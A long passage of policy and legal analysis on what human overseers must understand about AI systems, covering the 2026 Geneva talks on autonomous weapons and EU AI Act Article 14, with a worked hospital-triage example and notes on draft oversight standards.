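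The four words describe the weapon, whereas "are understood" describes what people know about it. A speaker for Nottingham University gave the Group definitions, which the United Nations transcript of 3 September records. Predictability means that people can reliably anticipate a weapon's outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions, which makes it possible to anticipate the weapon's effects. Reliability is the probability that the weapon functions correctly, and someone who knows its limits would know roughly what that probability is. Explainability means that people can understand its inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance. This covers reading an output and, on a demanding interpretation, knowing something about how the weapon works. Traceability means recording and reconstructing what the weapon did, which matters mostly after an attack, to investigators and to whoever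 plans the next one.

Pakistan gave the most systematic defence of the four words on 2 September. The draft asked humans to determine, from a weapon's anticipated effects, that using it would be lawful. Pakistan argued that they can do this only if the weapon's behaviour can be anticipated, and that the determination is meaningful only if the weapon then consistently behaves as anticipated. Other paragraphs of the draft required individual accountability and effective investigations, which Pakistan thought impossible without traceability and explainability. It therefore called the four words the "load-bearing connection" between human control and accountability. Brazil divided the words in the same way, deriving the first two from the duty to anticipate and limit effects and the other two from the need to hold people to account.

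Italy came closest to asking for knowledge of how systems work when it added that developers and users who understand how a system operates and reaches an outcome are better able to notice and correct its biases. The United Kingdom wanted a system's performance, behaviour and outputs to be explainable to the people who make decisions about developing and using it. It would have dropped "traceable" because it considered the term so closely related to explainability that one word would do.

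States objected for different reasons, and different wording could have addressed some of their objections. Russia said that it still did not understand what the concepts meant or how states would apply them, and offered to help define them. India could work with "predictable" and "reliable", but had reservations about "explainable" and "traceable", which lack a common interpretation and an obvious meaning for weapon design. The United Arab Emirates likewise saw no agreed technical or legal definition. This was a fair complaint about the draft, and Utrecht's speaker called it valid, but it is a much better reason to define the words, as Nottingham then did, than to remove them. Norway pointed out that the Group was only collecting elements for later negotiators, who could work out the meanings.

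Turkey objected to the standard. Its delegate said that it was technically unrealistic to expect a system that learns to be completely predictable, and asked the Chair to put the qualifier "adequately" back in front of "predictable and reliable". The Chair had removed such a qualifier to make the text less ambiguous. France, Australia, Singapore and Japan also wanted one, and France noted that total explainability may be neither possible nor necessary. Norway replied that nobody reading the text in good faith would think it required certainty, but it was willing to accept the qualifier. With the qualifier, a weapon would have to be predictable enough for the judgement a commander has to make. This is close to Horowitz and Scharre's standard of enough information for lawful use.

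Other objections were more fundamental. China proposed deleting "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" out of respect for states' sovereignty and different military circumstances. Israel would have kept only the reference to operating in a "sufficiently predictable and reliable manner". The United States had "serious concerns" about the item and suggested keeping only a reference to testing for reliability. Adding a definition or an adverb would not have satisfied these three states, because they doubted that an international text should set such requirements at all.

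### From "are understood" to "can be understood"

The American delegate raised a related objection to the opening sentence of the understanding clause, under which states should ensure that a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects "are understood". The delegate said there should be no "abstract requirement to understand the weapon system" because the law of armed conflict contains no such norm. The United States proposed that states should instead ensure, "as appropriate", that the capabilities, limitations and effects "can be understood", and that the clause should refer to the existing rules on attack.

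The next morning the Chair presented a revised draft with the same change of verb, which he called a small amendment. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, he made the change because an understanding is "difficult to ensure", whereas a state could ensure that the weapon can be understood.

The amended clause moves the requirement from people to the weapon and its documents. Suppose an army makes the officer's targeting software part of an autonomous weapon. The manufacturer has supplied a clear manual with the error rates for haze, rain and darkness, but the commander who activates the weapon has never opened it. The old wording would have required the state to prevent this, but the state meets the new wording because the weapon's limits can be understood. The amended clause also doesn't specify who must be able to understand the weapon. A lenient reader might accept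 that a specialist at the manufacturer could do so after a month with the test data, though that wouldn't help a commander who has ten minutes.

The Chair's reason has some merit. A government can test a weapon, write a manual and run a course, but it cannot guarantee what a commander will understand at a given moment. The European Union conceded the same point when it softened its AI literacy duty in July 2026. Still, without demanding a guarantee, the text could have asked states to confirm that commanders understand a weapon before they may activate it, much as armed forces examine pilots before letting them fly. The revised draft did keep its separate item on guidance and training, which helps, though people can attend training without learning much.

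The same revision removed "explainable", kept "predictable", "reliable" and "traceable", and restored the qualifier "adequately" before "reliable". Chile and Stop Killer Robots objected. The campaigners argued that explainability had always been one of the measures needed for a sufficient functional understanding of these systems. Most delegations still welcomed the draft as a balanced compromise, and several warned that any further cuts would upset that balance.

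### What the adopted report kept

Further cuts followed. States worked on the most disputed paragraphs in informal meetings without observers, so the transcripts do not record every concession or who asked for it. On the evening of 4 September the Chair suspended the formal session and proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device for finishing late without formally missing a deadline. States adopted the text in the early hours of 5 September, which is why sources give both dates. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

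Human Rights Watch reported that the final version removed the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, along with those to design and development and to ethical considerations. It also narrowed the relevant law from international law in general to humanitarian law. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened widely supported provisions by insisting on changes. The final version still contained a characterisation of autonomous weapons, an affirmation that compliance with the law requires human judgement and control, and restrictions on systems that cannot comply.

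The loss of "design and development" also matters for understanding. A commander can learn a weapon's limits only if someone has tested for them, and can read its display only if someone has designed it to be readable. That testing and design work has to happen long before anyone uses the weapon.

Human Rights Watch's account does not mention the sentence with "can be understood" or the ban on effects that cannot be anticipated. Paragraph numbers don't show whether either stayed in the text, because the numbering changed. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey referred to the paragraph on legal reviews as number 37 on the last evening, and it had been 38 the day before. The ban had been paragraph 32, but Turkey's mention of a paragraph 32 in the nearly final text does not show that the ban was still there.

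If the clauses around them survived, the removal of the four words took out labels more than substance, except for traceability. On 2 September, Utrecht's speaker had argued that the draft already expressed most of their substance elsewhere, with the ban on unforeseeable effects covering predictability, the clauses on testing and bias covering reliability, and the understanding clause covering explainability. Traceability had the least support in the rest of the text, and Utrecht proposed a sentence asking states to keep records such as operational logs. Ireland, however, wanted the words in the report so that later negotiators could "carry them forward", and those negotiators now have to argue for them again.

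### Should the law ban unpredictable weapons?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had asked states in August to keep both the ban and the four words. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argued that the two together put an existing prohibition into practice for a new kind of weapon. The law already forbids indiscriminate weapons and indiscriminate attacks, and a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit may strike civilians and soldiers alike.

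The Red Cross also asked for two rules that would reduce how much a commander needs to foresee. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The Red Cross found it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. The other would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. Its example of a target this would rule out was a civilian bus that carries troops for a time and then goes back to carrying passengers. A commander who activates a weapon against the bus has to foresee how the bus will be used when the weapon strikes. This is much less of a problem with a warship, which does not become a civilian object between activation and impact.

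The opponents gave different reasons. The United States argued that the ban was unclear and duplicated other paragraphs, and said it would not support a new prohibition on something existing prohibitions already cover. Israel argued that the word "anticipated" added a new legal standard, and wanted a ban only on weapons whose effects "cannot be limited". These objections conflict. If existing law already rules out weapons with unforeseeable effects, the ban adds some repetition but no new burden. Otherwise, the ban would change the law, and states have to decide whether they want that change. Israel's objection is more revealing because it identifies a weapon that the ban would stop and that current law, as Israel reads it, might allow.

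Turkey was concerned about the legal effect of the whole text. Before adoption, it put on record that the elements create no new obligations, that their references to human control and judgement set no standards beyond existing law, and that nobody should use the Group's work as a step towards a binding instrument. It added that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. This position would limit what outsiders could learn about how a weapon works. Turkey also considered it unsettled which individual is responsible when a weapon selects and engages a target without human intervention. The Chair replied that the draft contained terms such as traceability, predictability and reliability precisely because of this difficulty.

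Russia accepted the substance of several prohibitions but wanted them phrased as "must not be used". It rejected provisions that told states which domestic mechanisms to set up, as interference in their internal affairs. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, Russia and the United States prefer national guidelines to binding international rules. National guidelines can be demanding, as Directive 3000.09 was in 2023. Their weakness is that each government decides how much its own commanders must understand, while the people most likely to be harmed by a misjudgement usually live in another country.

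Supporters of a treaty replied that the Convention is meant to go beyond existing law. Ireland described the general law as "a floor, not a ceiling". Ireland and the Red Cross both pointed to the Convention's amended protocol on mines, which restates general rules and then adds specific ones, including technical design requirements. That precedent rebuts the claim that states cannot properly agree on such detail under this Convention, but they need not do so here, and because the body works by consensus, the objectors could block agreement without winning the argument.

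The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The two-year mandate of 21 November left open whether they will conclude one at all. Anews reported that the Red Cross responded by repeating its call for a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. To draft such a ban, the Group will have to decide how unpredictable a weapon must be before the ban applies, and whether the test is what a specialist could foresee or what the commander who activates the weapon actually foresees.

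## What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires an overseer to understand

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to supply a high-risk system in such a way that overseers "are enabled" to understand it. The Act leaves it mostly to the deployer whether a particular overseer actually does. Article 14 resembles the Geneva proposal, whose drafters moved from requiring that people understand a weapon to requiring that the weapon "can be understood", but Article 14 is adopted law.

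Paragraph 1 of Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The purpose, under paragraph 2, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Under paragraph 3, the provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Paragraph 4 lists five things the provider must enable the overseer to do, and paragraph 5 adds a rule for systems that identify people at a distance. The European Commission's online copy marks passages changed by the July 2026 amendments, and none are marked in Article 14.

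### From "fully" to "properly"

The Commission's April 2021 proposal required overseers to be able to "fully understand the capacities and limitations" of a high-risk system. The adopted text changed this to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations". Even the engineers who train a large neural network rarely know all its limitations, so the original wording, taken literally, could have kept many systems off the market.

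The national governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council, seem to have dropped "fully" first. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), a compromise draft from France's time as chair in early 2022, appears to strike the word out. According to its cover note, the changes to paragraph 4 were meant to make clear that meeting the technical requirements for oversight is the provider's responsibility, and to keep those requirements from becoming "too excessive". The note does not discuss "fully" separately.

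The European Parliament also wanted less than full understanding. Its June 2023 amendments said that overseers should "be aware of and sufficiently understand the relevant capacities and limitations". The wording with "properly" was in place by January 2024. The negotiators' draft from that month, reproduced in Schönherr's *AI-Act Draft* (2024), labels the whole line as coming from the Council's negotiating position. But "relevant" was also in Parliament's version, so the label does not settle who chose each word. The draft also does not explain why "properly" was chosen over "sufficiently".

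The two adverbs may mean the same in practice, but "properly" suggests that the quality of the understanding matters as well as the amount. The nurse would not properly understand the triage system's limits if she knew that it was right for 94 per cent of patients but assumed that this rate held for every kind of patient. The word "relevant" narrows what an overseer must understand. A weakness with small children, for example, is relevant in a general hospital but not in a clinic that treats only adults. The provider first decides what is relevant, before the system reaches any hospital, and may not foresee every setting.

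Negotiators also left out Parliament's proposed amendment to Article 13, the transparency provision. It would have required users to understand a system by "generally knowing how the AI system works and what data it processes", well enough to explain its decisions to the people affected. The Geneva texts also don't include this kind of knowledge of how a system works. The January 2024 draft only requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately.

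Some readers had never thought that "fully understand" required knowing how the system works. *Translational model for Human Oversight measures*, a paper on the original proposal by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, suggested meeting the requirement with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for the system to give a different result. The nurse might learn that a patient would move up ten places if his pulse were above 120, which she can use without knowing anything about algorithms. But each explanation concerns one output, so these explanations help her interpret outputs more than they help her learn the system's limits. She could read hundreds of them and still not discover that the system is unreliable for small children.

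### The five abilities in paragraph 4

The table sets each ability beside the kind of understanding it requires. The entry for point (d) is disputed.

| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | Kind of understanding |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor the system's operation | Knowledge of limits; some anticipation of effects |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | None of the five kinds, since it concerns the overseer and not the system |
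| (c) | Correctly interpret the output | Reading an output |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Knowledge of limits; perhaps checking an output |
| (e) | Intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely | Some anticipation of effects |

Point (a) requires overseers to anticipate how the system will perform, because monitoring is meant to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", and overseers need to know what to expect before they can notice the unexpected. If a triage system usually puts about five of forty patients in its most urgent group and one night puts fifteen there, the nurse should consider whether an event such as a bus crash has brought in more urgent cases or the system has a fault. The 2021 proposal said that overseers should be able to detect and address signs of such problems "as soon as possible".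 The adopted text still refers to detecting and addressing them but omits that phrase.

Point (b) requires a kind of self-knowledge, similar to the part of the tracing condition that requires someone to appreciate their own responsibility. The nurse has to remember that she is likely to go along with the ranking, especially when she is tired or busy. Parliament wanted providers to ensure that overseers were "specifically made aware" of this risk and of confirmation bias. The adopted text requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which is more demanding because it covers the whole time they use the system. But being aware of a bias does not necessarily stop someone from acting on it.

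The word "correctly" in point (c) applies to what an output means, not to whether it is true. If the system ranks a man as low urgency and the nurse takes the rank to mean "can wait", she has interpreted it correctly, even if he is having a heart attack. A provider could therefore satisfy point (c) with a system that makes serious mistakes, as long as its display is clear.

Point (e) requires that the overseer be able to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". Someone who stops the triage system therefore needs to know what happens to the queue. If the screen goes blank and doctors take patients in order of arrival, stopping the system could be more dangerous than leaving it on. Parliament had proposed an exception for cases where human interference would increase the risks or harm the system's performance. The adopted article doesn't include it, so a provider cannot leave out the means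 of stopping a system merely because the system usually does better than the overseer.

Paragraph 4 puts much less emphasis on anticipating effects than the weapons draft does, and much more on interpreting outputs, because the overseer of a civilian system usually has a stream of outputs to look at. Knowledge of the system's limits is the only kind of knowledge that both texts explicitly mention.

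### Does overriding an output require checking it?

Point (d) gives the overseer a power, but the Act does not specify what she must know to use it. She may need to be able to tell, independently of the system, whether a particular output is right or, on a weaker reading, only to know when to distrust the system.

The stronger reading can be supported by the wording of point (d), which applies "in any particular situation" and lets the overseer set aside "the output". An overseer who cannot tell good outputs from bad ones could use this power only at random, which would not reduce any risk. Baum and Laux likewise argue that effective oversight requires an assessment at least partly independent of the system. Their example is a clinician who supervises an early-warning system in intensive care. After long use, the clinician has absorbed the system's way of recognising a patient in danger and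 relies on it even when overriding an alert. The clinician can still override alerts but has lost part of the ability to check them. Paragraph 1 requires systems that people can oversee effectively, so if effective oversight needs the ability to check, the requirement implicitly includes it.

The best evidence for the weaker reading is in the next paragraph of the article, which requires two people to have "separately verified and confirmed" an identification. The legislators therefore knew how to require a check, and paragraph 4 contains no comparable words. Recital 73, the part of the preamble that explains human oversight, also fits this reading. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, a commentary by the Polish lawyer Krzysztof Wojdyło, quotes and summarises the recital as calling for mechanisms that guide and inform overseers, where appropriate, so that they can decide whether,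 when and how to intervene. A warning that a patient is unlike those in the training data would be such a mechanism, because it helps the nurse know when to distrust the ranking without telling her what the right ranking is.

If the nurse had to examine every patient thoroughly to confirm each rank, the system would save no time. A general duty to check would also rule out systems that hospitals buy because they detect things people miss.

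A hypothetical example shows which errors an overseer can catch under each reading. Suppose the system ranks 200 patients in a day, of whom 20 are small children, and seriously misjudges 5 of the children and 9 of the other 180 patients. A nurse who knows about the weakness with children ignores the ranking for all 20 and sends them straight to a doctor. This deals with 5 of the 14 errors but also sets aside 15 correct rankings. She misses the other 9 errors because nothing she knows about the system's limits distinguishes those patients from the rest, and she could find them only by looking at the patients themselves.

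Knowing when to distrust a system also isn't enough without an alternative to its output. In the example, the alternative was a doctor with time to see 20 children. Someone still has to check the patients, though it doesn't have to be the overseer.

In his commentary in In Principle, Wojdyło proposes choosing between the readings according to whether a mistake can be undone. If it can, the overseer may review a selection of results afterwards, such as those people have challenged. Otherwise, the overseer must be able to examine each case before the output takes effect. His example is a system that monitors several thousand students during an exam and removes those it flags for suspected cheating. A removed student loses the exam for good, so someone must have time to look at each incident first. He thinks such review is realistic for the exam but very difficult for systems that run critical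 infrastructure.

Wojdyło's test is the most sensible of the available answers, though it is one lawyer's interpretation, and no court can apply the article to a provider until the duties start. It requires checking where checking does the most good, and elsewhere knowledge of the system's limits is enough. The test is stricter for the nurse than one might expect, because although she can change a ranking in seconds, she can't undo the delay if a low rank has left a man with a heart attack waiting for two hours. A low rank would therefore need some human check before the patient is left to wait, even if only a quick look by an experienced nurse.

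### How much understanding is enough

Three expressions in Article 14 determine how much it requires of an overseer, and the most demanding is "effectively overseen" in paragraph 1. Baum and Laux contrast it with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". Read literally, Article 22 might not cover a process in which a person approves every decision without thinking, but such a person would not satisfy Article 14. On their account, an overseer is systematically prepared and in a position to monitor the system consciously and intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. They concede that it is hard to say how large a reduction is sufficient, because there is no established measure of "safe enough".

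Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", which can raise the standard as well as lower it. The triage system acts unless someone intervenes, and its mistakes can be fatal. Its overseer therefore needs better support than someone supervising software that suggests which job applications to read first, at least if a recruiter will eventually read them all.

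The qualification "as appropriate and proportionate" in paragraph 4 applies to the five abilities themselves. The Commission had proposed "as appropriate to the circumstances", and the French draft of 2022 added "and proportionate". According to Wojdyło, proportionality adjusts how intensive the oversight is, so a low-risk system might need only periodic monitoring. Appropriateness adapts the oversight to the kind of system, so an overseer might not need the option of leaving a system unused if its effects are easy to undo. But he warns against using "appropriate" as an excuse to leave out an ability altogether. In every case, he would require real human oversight, the power to halt the system, and some way of preventing or reversing harm.

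Time pressure in a crowded emergency department makes the nurse more likely to follow a bad ranking. That is a reason to make the system's important limits easier to grasp, perhaps by showing a warning beside every child's name. A provider might argue that a brief summary of the limits is proportionate because the nurse has no time for detailed understanding, but time pressure does not make the important limits less relevant.

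Article 14 does not quantify these expressions. It does not specify what share of errors an overseer should catch or how an authority would establish that the overseer understands enough. Technical standards could make the requirement more precise, but until they do, providers have considerable freedom to choose their own threshold.

### Two people to confirm a match

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance by comparing their physical features, usually the face, with a database. Under paragraph 5, the deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is the only place where Article 14 expressly requires people to check an output. It makes them what Baum and Laux call a gate rather than a switch, because the system's match has no consequences until they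 confirm it.

The French Presidency added the word "separately" to make the rule effective. Suppose each person accepts 20 per cent of false matches. If they judge independently, both will accept only 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2). If the second person sees that a colleague has approved the match and always agrees, the figure stays at 20 per cent. The real figure could fall anywhere between the two, because even people who check separately may be misled by the same blurred photograph or high score on the screen.

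The check does not require much knowledge of the software, because two people can compare faces without knowing how the system found them. But it helps to know that a system searching a very large database for the most similar face tends to make false matches between people who really do look alike. Human judgement is also least reliable in these cases, so an untrained person may treat a strong resemblance as better evidence than it is.

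The rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which applies where EU or national law considers two separate checks disproportionate. A shop that lawfully used such a system would need two people to confirm a match, while a police force might not, even though a false match by the police could lead to an arrest. The five abilities in paragraph 4 still apply to the police system, but it is unsettled whether they include the ability to check a match.

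### What the provider and the deployer each have to do

Under Article 16, the provider must ensure that a high-risk system meets the requirements of Article 14. The provider has to make oversight possible, but the Act does not expressly require a system that will not run without an overseer, as Wojdyło points out in *In Principle*.

Article 26 sets out the deployer's main duties. The deployer must take appropriate technical and organisational measures to use the system in accordance with the provider's instructions, and must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Authority and support matter because a nurse who knows a ranking is wrong can do little if only a consultant may change it, or if nobody can cover her other work while she looks into it.

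No sentence in the Act plainly obliges a deployer to keep a high-risk system under human oversight, but Wojdyło argues that the Act does require it. Read literally, Article 26 could mean only that a deployer who chooses to have an overseer must choose a competent one, and the article also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources for oversight. Wojdyło considers this drafting a serious defect but rejects the literal reading. The provider's instructions must describe the oversight measures, and deployers must follow the instructions, so they must carry out those measures. Article 27 requires certain deployers to describe how they implement oversight when they assess a system's impact on fundamental rights, which would make little sense if oversight were optional. Recital 73 also refers to people ensuring that systems "are used as intended" and that someone addresses their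 effects throughout their life. His interpretation is much stronger, because a duty to build systems that people can oversee would achieve little if deployers could leave them unsupervised. However, if a careless provider's instructions don't mention oversight, the argument from the instructions fails, and the duty has to rest on the clause about assigning competent people and on the preamble.

The July 2026 change that reduced the AI literacy duty to one of effort affects the duty in Article 26 less than it might seem, because it concerns only general literacy. Article 26 is stricter. It concerns the competence that overseers actually have, so a hospital does not fulfil it just by making an effort. A recital in a March 2026 document of the European Parliament (2026), also about general literacy, would have gone further than the July change and placed the literacy duty on member states and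 the Commission, who were to encourage companies to train their staff, on the grounds that an obligation on companies creates an additional burden, particularly for smaller ones.

The two provisions overlap. According to Wojdyło, the competence required by Article 26 includes "an adequate level of AI literacy" under Recital 91. In 2023 Parliament wanted Article 14 itself to require a sufficient level of literacy from anyone in charge of oversight. The adopted article does not include this requirement, so the literacy an overseer needs depends on how authorities interpret "competence" in Article 26.

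### How everyone can comply while the nurse understands little

Suppose the duties already apply to the triage system. The provider has tested it and found that it is unreliable for small children and sometimes gives a middle rank because it has too little data to judge. Both facts are in the instructions, and a small grey symbol marks the ranks based on too little data. The nurse can change any rank or switch the system off. If it is switched off, the screen shows the patients in the order a conventional triage scale would give. In trials, nurses who had just completed the training used all of this correctly.

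The hospital chooses a nurse with twelve years' experience in emergency care. It sends her on the two-hour course the instructions recommend, gives her written authority to change the order, and names a colleague she can call. The hospital's file contains a certificate, a job description and a rota.

Four months later, on a crowded night, she has forgotten what the grey symbol means. A man with vague symptoms is in the middle of the list with that symbol beside his name, and she assumes the system has rated him fit to wait. She could examine him, and would probably notice something is wrong, but there are forty patients and nothing on the screen seems urgent.

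The nurse is not in breach, because Articles 14 and 26 place no duties on her. The provider can point to its trials as evidence that it enabled her to understand the system. An authority could answer that people must be able to oversee systems effectively "during the period in which they are in use", which for this product includes crowded nights months after the training course. A symbol that people forget might then be a design fault. This argument is plausible, but it would need evidence that many trained nurses misread the symbol, not just one.

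The hospital is at greater legal risk. If the nurse does not know what the symbol means, she arguably lacks the "necessary" competence, even if she has a certificate. The hospital can answer that she is highly competent and completed the recommended course, and that Article 26 does not mention repeat tests. Much depends on whether an authority assesses her competence as it was on the day of the course or on the night in question. The purpose of oversight favours the night in question, though the hospital could more easily document her competence on the day of the course.

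So it is possible that no one has broken the law, and if someone has, it would probably be hard to prove. A breach is clearer when someone has failed to supply something they should have. The case would be simple if the provider had known about the weakness with children and left it out of the instructions, or if the hospital had put a receptionist in charge of the ranking. A breach is harder to establish when everyone has supplied what they should, but the person who needs the understanding never gained it or has since lost it.

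### Whether a provider may sell a system nobody can properly understand

A high-risk system must meet Article 14's requirements before its provider places it on the market. If nobody can properly understand the system's relevant limits, the provider cannot enable an overseer to understand them. On a strict reading, the Act therefore prohibits selling such a system. According to *In Principle*, Article 79 also lets a national authority order the withdrawal of a system that presents a risk and does not comply with the Act.

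The prohibition would be narrower than it sounds because it concerns a system's limits rather than how the system works. A triage model whose millions of parameters no one can interpret could be lawful if the provider has tested it thoroughly and can tell hospitals where it fails. If its failures follow a pattern too complicated for any nurse to remember, the provider might comply by restricting its use, for example by selling it only for adults with one of ten common complaints. The difficult case is a system whose important limits the provider has not been able to find.

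Wojdyło does not discuss that case directly, but he addresses the related objection that people cannot properly oversee a machine whose abilities exceed their own. He treats the oversight requirement as the legislators' deliberate choice to keep people in charge despite such doubts, on the ground that only people can grasp the wider context in which a system operates. Where a system's design conflicts with Article 14, he would change the design before relaxing the requirement, and he accepts that this will make some systems slower or less efficient. For a system with unknown limits, this approach would mean restricting it until its limits are known, or not selling it.

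The opposing argument relies on the words "relevant" and "proportionate". No provider knows every limit of its product, but one that states "we have not tested this system on pregnant women" has given the nurse useful information, because she can then ignore the ranking for pregnant patients, much as she does for small children. Such disclosures help only with gaps that the provider knows about. A general warning that the system may fail in unforeseen ways gives her no reason to distrust one ranking more than another.

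The strict reading is therefore convincing where a provider knows so little that an overseer would have no basis for judgment, but unreasonable if applied to every remaining uncertainty. The Act does not specify a limit between these extremes. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act rests on the tacit assumption that systems have clear boundaries at deployment and fairly stable risks, and that its approach to oversight seems ill-suited to agents meant to work largely without people. For a system that fits those assumptions, such as a triage model that stays the same from month to month, a provider can at least list which patient groups it has and has not tested the system on.

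## How an overseer's understanding is supplied and checked

An overseer mostly learns about a system from other people. The provider tests it and puts some of the results in the instructions for use. Designers turn some of those results into on-screen warnings and symbols, and a trainer explains them. Information can be lost at each step, and the person who doesn't receive it will often have trouble noticing that it's missing.

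### From the provider's tests to the nurse

In the earlier example, the triage system seriously misjudged 5 of 20 small children but only 9 of the other 180 patients. A provider will discover this weakness only if it tests the system on enough children. If its test data include just 12, there is about a one-in-six chance that the system misjudges at most one, and one error in 12 is only slightly worse than the overall rate of 7 per cent.

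Outsiders are unlikely to catch this before the system goes on sale, because Article 43 of the AI Act lets the provider of a triage system assess its own compliance. VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), guidance from a German technology association, explains that the provider must verify its oversight measures as part of its risk management and assess them in the technical documentation. An authority that reads the documentation later would still have to ask which patients the tests left out.

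The provider must pass its findings to the hospital through the instructions for use, which Article 13 requires to be concise, complete, correct and clear. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks, and the oversight measures. Where appropriate, they must also give the system's performance for particular groups of people and help the deployer interpret its output. Article 13 therefore gives an overseer good support in knowing the system's limits and reading its output. It gives less support in anticipating the system's effects, because the provider doesn't know local conditions, such as how many patients the hospital gets on a Saturday night.

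It is hard to make instructions both concise and complete. A provider might find that the system misjudged a quarter of the children under five at two test hospitals, but write only that performance may vary with age, which is correct but gives the nurse nothing to act on. Even if a careful buyer notices the vagueness and asks for figures, the nurse may not see them. The provider writes the instructions for the deployer, so they may stay in the hospital's purchasing department, and Article 13 does not require anyone to pass them on to the nurse.

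A good interface can inform the nurse directly, without relying on the purchasing department to pass information on. If the system shows a warning beside every small child's name, she sees it when she needs it, even if she has never opened the manual. But displays also simplify, and the grey symbol for ranks based on too little data doesn't show which data are missing. The provider could find out in trials whether nurses misread the symbol, but only if it tests them again some months after their training.

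Training is the hospital's responsibility, and its effects wear off, as they did for the nurse who forgot the grey symbol. The provider may also release a new version with different weaknesses. The hospital's file shows neither change, and the nurse may not notice, because someone who has forgotten that a limitation exists has no reason to look it up.

The system's records could reveal some of these losses. AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, recommends in its guide to human oversight that the system record both what it proposed and what the responsible person finally decided. Someone at a hospital with such records would have to check how often nurses move small children up the list, but this would take little effort. If nurses never do, either the provider has fixed the weakness or the warning isn't reaching them.

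### A European standard that is still a draft

The Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write technical standards that turn Articles 13 and 14 into instructions engineers can follow. Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding legal requirement. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* bulletin of 2 December 2026, EN 18286 was the first AI Act standard to gain this status. It concerns providers' quality management and does not affect what an overseer knows.

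The draft European standard prEN 18229-1 originally covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and VDE still described it that way in February 2026. The drafters then split it. In March, Serbia's standards institute, ISS (2026), registered a separate Part 3 on transparency and human oversight. By May, Part 1 covered only logging, as CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows. Transparency is now in Part 2, and Part 3 covers only human oversight. Older guides that cite prEN 18229-1 for oversight, including the Spanish one, now point to the wrong document.

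DIN, the German standards institute, says it published the draft of Part 3 on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The draft does not yet give providers any presumption of compliance. Its table of contents, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It also lists clauses on how quickly a person must react, on overload, and on systems where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible.

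Several clauses concern the understanding of "designated persons", the draft's term for overseers. They cover help with interpreting outputs, training material, awareness of automation bias, and testing for it. The only heading on competence is about people who review biometric matches. No heading mentions testing whether designated persons know the system's limits, although a clause on training could contain such a test. According to DIN's summary of the scope, the standard is meant primarily for organisations that place systems on the market or put them into service. It is therefore better suited to improving the material a nurse receives than to checking what she remembers of it.

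The choice among the draft's categories matters for the triage system. An alert could reach the nurse in time to help a misjudged patient, whereas retrospective review would reveal the error only after the patient had waited.

Standards for the start of the chain are further behind. A planned Part 4 will cover accuracy, which determines what a provider measures and reports, and DIN lists the German project for it as having begun only on 4 August 2026. International guidance on human oversight in general, ISO/IEC 42105, is also in preparation. Comments on a draft closed in February, according to DIN's *Information technology* (2025).

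Outsiders have had difficulty following this work. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, April 2026) reported that confidentiality rules covered most of the drafts, and that CEN and CENELEC planned to publish six of the most delayed standards directly after a positive vote, aiming to finish by the end of the year. A hospital that wanted to comment on Part 3 could later buy the draft from the German institute for 105.20 euros or more. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho raised the matter with the Commission on 27 November.

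The Commission's 2026 draft guidelines cover which AI systems count as high-risk, so they do not explain what an overseer has to know. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that the Commission consulted on them from 19 May to 23 June. As Mondaq's *EU AI Act* summarises them, human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk category, and oversight is a condition of complying with the rules for that category. A hospital therefore cannot argue that its triage system is low-risk because a nurse watches it.

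### Spain's deliberate errors

AESIA's guide, dated 10 December 2025, is more practical, though it is not binding and AESIA offers it only until the standards arrive. AESIA starts from the principle that people can monitor a system only if they understand how it works, but the measures it recommends help people interpret outputs without requiring them to know how the model calculates them. AESIA recommends that the system explain its outputs in natural language suited to each role, so that a doctor receives medical information and a technician receives technical information. It also recommends counterfactual explanations.

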